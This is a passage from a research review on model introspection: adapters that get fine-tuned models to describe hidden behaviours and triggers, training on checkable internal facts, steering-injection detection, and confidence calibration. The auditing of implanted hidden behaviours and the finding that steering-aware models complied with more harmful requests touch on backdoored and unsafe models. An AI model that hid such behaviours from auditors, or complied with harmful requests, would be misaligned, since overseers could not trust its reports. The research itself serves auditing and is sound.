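Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), requires a new adapter for each model and access to the data used to fine-tune it. They first run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 of its training prompts and on the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference between its activations at the end of the two kinds of prompt gives a behaviour direction, v. They then train the adapter to minimise

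L = L_text + λ_A · L_align + λ_S · L_stable,

where the weights λ_A and λ_S are 1 and 10 in their main experiments.

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The adapter learns to continue 37 general self-descriptions, none of which mentions a particular behaviour. One, for example, begins by saying a user might find something unusual. This training keeps the model from refusing to answer or drifting into another language.

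The second term brings the behaviour direction into the run in which the model describes itself. If h is the model's activations at a given layer,

L_align = average over layers of max(0, η − cos(h, v)).

The loss falls to zero once the cosine similarity between h and v reaches η, which they set at 0.2.

On its own, this could make the model reply in French when it should be saying that it replies in French. The third term therefore uses a direction s, which separates describing a habit in English from displaying it. Kutsyk and Zieliński derive it from 168 pairs of responses with the same content, one of each kind. Then

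L_stable = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(h, s)),

where τ is a threshold for each layer. The term has no effect while the model is writing normal English and pulls it back when it starts to perform the habit.

SAR detected all seven behaviours. Its average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, although both averages include an eighth model with no hidden behaviour. The introspection adapter did better on the German nationalism model. Across all eight models, the judge model marked 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's as describing the wrong behaviour. Six independent raters found a smaller difference, counting 1.3 to 1.7 times as many such answers from the introspection adapter as from SAR.

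Removing parts of the method from the French-reply model shows what each part contributes. The rates in these tests are lower than the hit rates above because they include only English answers that name the right behaviour, measured at one fixed point in training.

| Version of SAR | Correct descriptions, out of all answers | Replies mostly in French, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.6% | 7 |
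| Without the text loss | 0.0% | 498 |
| Without the behaviour direction | 4.8% | 1 |
| Without the stabilising term | 5.2% | 0 |
| Random direction in place of the behaviour direction | 0.0% | 0 |

For the random direction, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the same arbitrary rotation to every layer's behaviour direction. The directions kept their lengths and the angles between them, but no longer represented the behaviour. The adapter then produced no correct descriptions, so it had not simply learned to guess likely habits from the general questions. Part of the drop may come from the disruption, since results were better with no direction than with a wrong one.

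### Whether the model knew

These adapters can get an accurate description out of a fine-tuned model, which is useful to an auditor. It is less clear whether the model had an estimate of its behaviour before the adapter was added.

SAR can't settle this, because it supplies the information that may have been missing. It takes the behaviour direction from runs on the fine-tuning data and trains the adapter to reproduce that direction when the model is asked about itself. Miao and Ungar's system for correcting stated confidence also moved an estimate from one run to another. SAR succeeded, as one would expect if the information had been inactive when the model was asked.

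Kutsyk and Zieliński present evidence that the reports follow what the model has learned. They trained a separate SAR adapter for each of five stages in the training of the French-reply model. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the habit, and rose above 0.50 once it had largely learned it. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so the reports weren't just paraphrases of it. But a decoder outside the model could show the same rise if it read the behaviour direction, which also changes as the model learns.

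A steering experiment hints at a second fault. Kutsyk and Zieliński added the behaviour direction to the French-reply model's activations while it answered the questions, without an adapter. With the best settings they found, the model gave a correct description in English for only 8% of the questions, compared with 89% with SAR. This suggests that making the information active was not enough, and that the adapter also had to improve the readout. However, they tested only one model, and strong steering tended to make it answer in French.

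The introspection adapter is a better test in principle, since its only information about a new model comes from that model's weights and activations. But the adapter also changes the computation it reads from. It might combine traces in the weights into an estimate that the original model never formed, much as a flexible probe can compute an answer instead of reading one from the model. Geiping therefore treats both kinds of adapter as only partly cases of a model describing itself.

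A researcher could narrow this down by restricting the adapter to the last few layers and asking for a one-word answer. The activations entering those layers would then come entirely from the original model. If the adapted model could still describe behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data, the original model's activations probably already contained the information when it was asked the question.

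Even a correct description of a behaviour may be too incomplete to predict when it will occur. Both adapters can report that a model inserts French phrases without identifying the trigger, and they often give a false one, such as a greeting in Spanish.

### Facts that can be checked exactly

Geiping trained models to answer questions about their own computation that have exact answers. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. Other questions concern the model's next-token probabilities, their entropy, or what the logit lens would show at a given layer.

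Training changes the weights, and with them the correct answers, so Geiping also had to keep the labels current. He took each label from the same run that the model was training on at that moment, and never stored answers. The first stage of training uses fixed question templates and the second uses conversations that the model writes itself, but in both the label describes the current model.

The main experiments used LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with 32 experts in most of its layers. The table compares the model's accuracy after both stages with that of a lookup table that gives the most common answer for the same token, layer and type of question.

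| Question about a token | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert did this layer rank highest? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| How much of the routing weight did it receive? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the likeliest next token, apart from the one that followed? | <0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| What was the entropy of the next-token probabilities? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
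| Which token ranked k-th in the logit lens at this layer? | <0.01% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| From which layer did the top prediction stay the same? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

So the model learned to report some internal facts well and others hardly at all. The lookup table is a weak baseline because it ignores the words around the token. A predictor that used the whole text might do better without any access to the model's activations.

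Geiping also tested whether the reports change when the internal state changes and the text does not. Small rounding differences between two ways of running the model sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts comes first. The trained model usually named one of the two but could only guess which had come first. When he forced the router to choose differently, the model's reports were right more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on the model's actual routing, but not precisely enough to distinguish nearly tied experts.

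These abilities hardly extended to other kinds of self-knowledge. Perez and Long had suggested in 2023 that training on checkable questions might make models' other self-reports more reliable. In Geiping's experiments, accuracy at predicting single replies fell from 41.3% before training to between 38.4% and 39.9% after both stages. The model trained on next-token questions detected 20.6% of injected concepts, up from none, but also claimed an injection in 34.9% of trials without one.

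Training did not improve stated confidence either. The same model, LFM2.5, had learned to report the entropy of its predictions, which is closely related to the token probabilities that often detect errors better than a model's words do. Yet the AUC of its stated confidence on trivia questions was 0.78 before training and 0.75 after. Learning to report entropy on request evidently did not make the model use it when asked how sure it was. LFM2.5 is small, though, and a larger model might do so.

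Training models directly on injections works much better. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering and name the injected concept. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms on runs without injections.

By the reasoning at the start of this section, success on new concepts suggests that the models already had the information and needed only a better readout. Rivera and Africa's account of the mechanism supports this only in part. The original models already carried the effects of an injection forward through their layers, but in a different direction for each concept. Fine-tuning turned these effects towards one shared direction, which the model could use to report that it had been steered. Because this shared signal was at least partly new, training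 had helped to build the internal estimate, under the narrower definition of that term, as well as the readout.

The models detected other kinds of steering better when the new directions were more similar to those used in training (correlation above 0.9). The ability therefore generalized across concepts but was limited to one type of steering. Despite this ability, steering pushed the trained models into wrong answers on a set of factual questions more easily than it did the originals. The trained models also complied with more harmful requests than the originals, even without steering.

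### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Cacioli tried to repair the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well than the model's activations did. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, with some randomness. The share of correct answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned an adapter on the model's most common answer to each question, paired with the target confidence.

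His preregistered experiment failed. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right. The target confidence for almost all of these was 95%, so the model could do well in training by outputting 95% every time. The AUC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then trained another adapter on all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned to do. The AUC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the spread of the original model's first-token probabilities. A control adapter, trained with the confidence figures shuffled among the questions, reached only 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the figures, not on practice at giving them.

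The new reports were crude. The model stated 5% confidence on 494 of the 1,000 test questions and was right on 22.3% of them. It stated 95% on 498 and was right on 77.1%. It had answered most of the training questions correctly either every time or never, so the training data contained few examples of moderate confidence.

Training seems to have repaired the readout, since a probe on the original model's activations had reached an AUC of 0.837 and the trained reports stayed below that. But the adapter may not have used the same information as the probe. Cacioli notes that it may have learned surface features of questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Training a second model on the same questions and confidence figures would show how much can be learned from them without access to the first model's activations.

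The training also changed the answers, so the new confidence ratings applied to different answers from the original model's. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The adapter may have learned to produce answers whose correctness is easier to judge. On multiple-choice exam questions, which were not in the training, the AUC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. A change in the format of the replies may explain some of these gains. The shuffled control is a poor comparison because it usually wrote long explanations, and Cacioli could extract an answer in only 66 of 498 cases.

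Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add only a confidence rating. The answers would stay fixed, so any improvement in the reports would not come from a change in behaviour. Training a second model on the same ratings would then show whether the improvement came from patterns that any model could learn.
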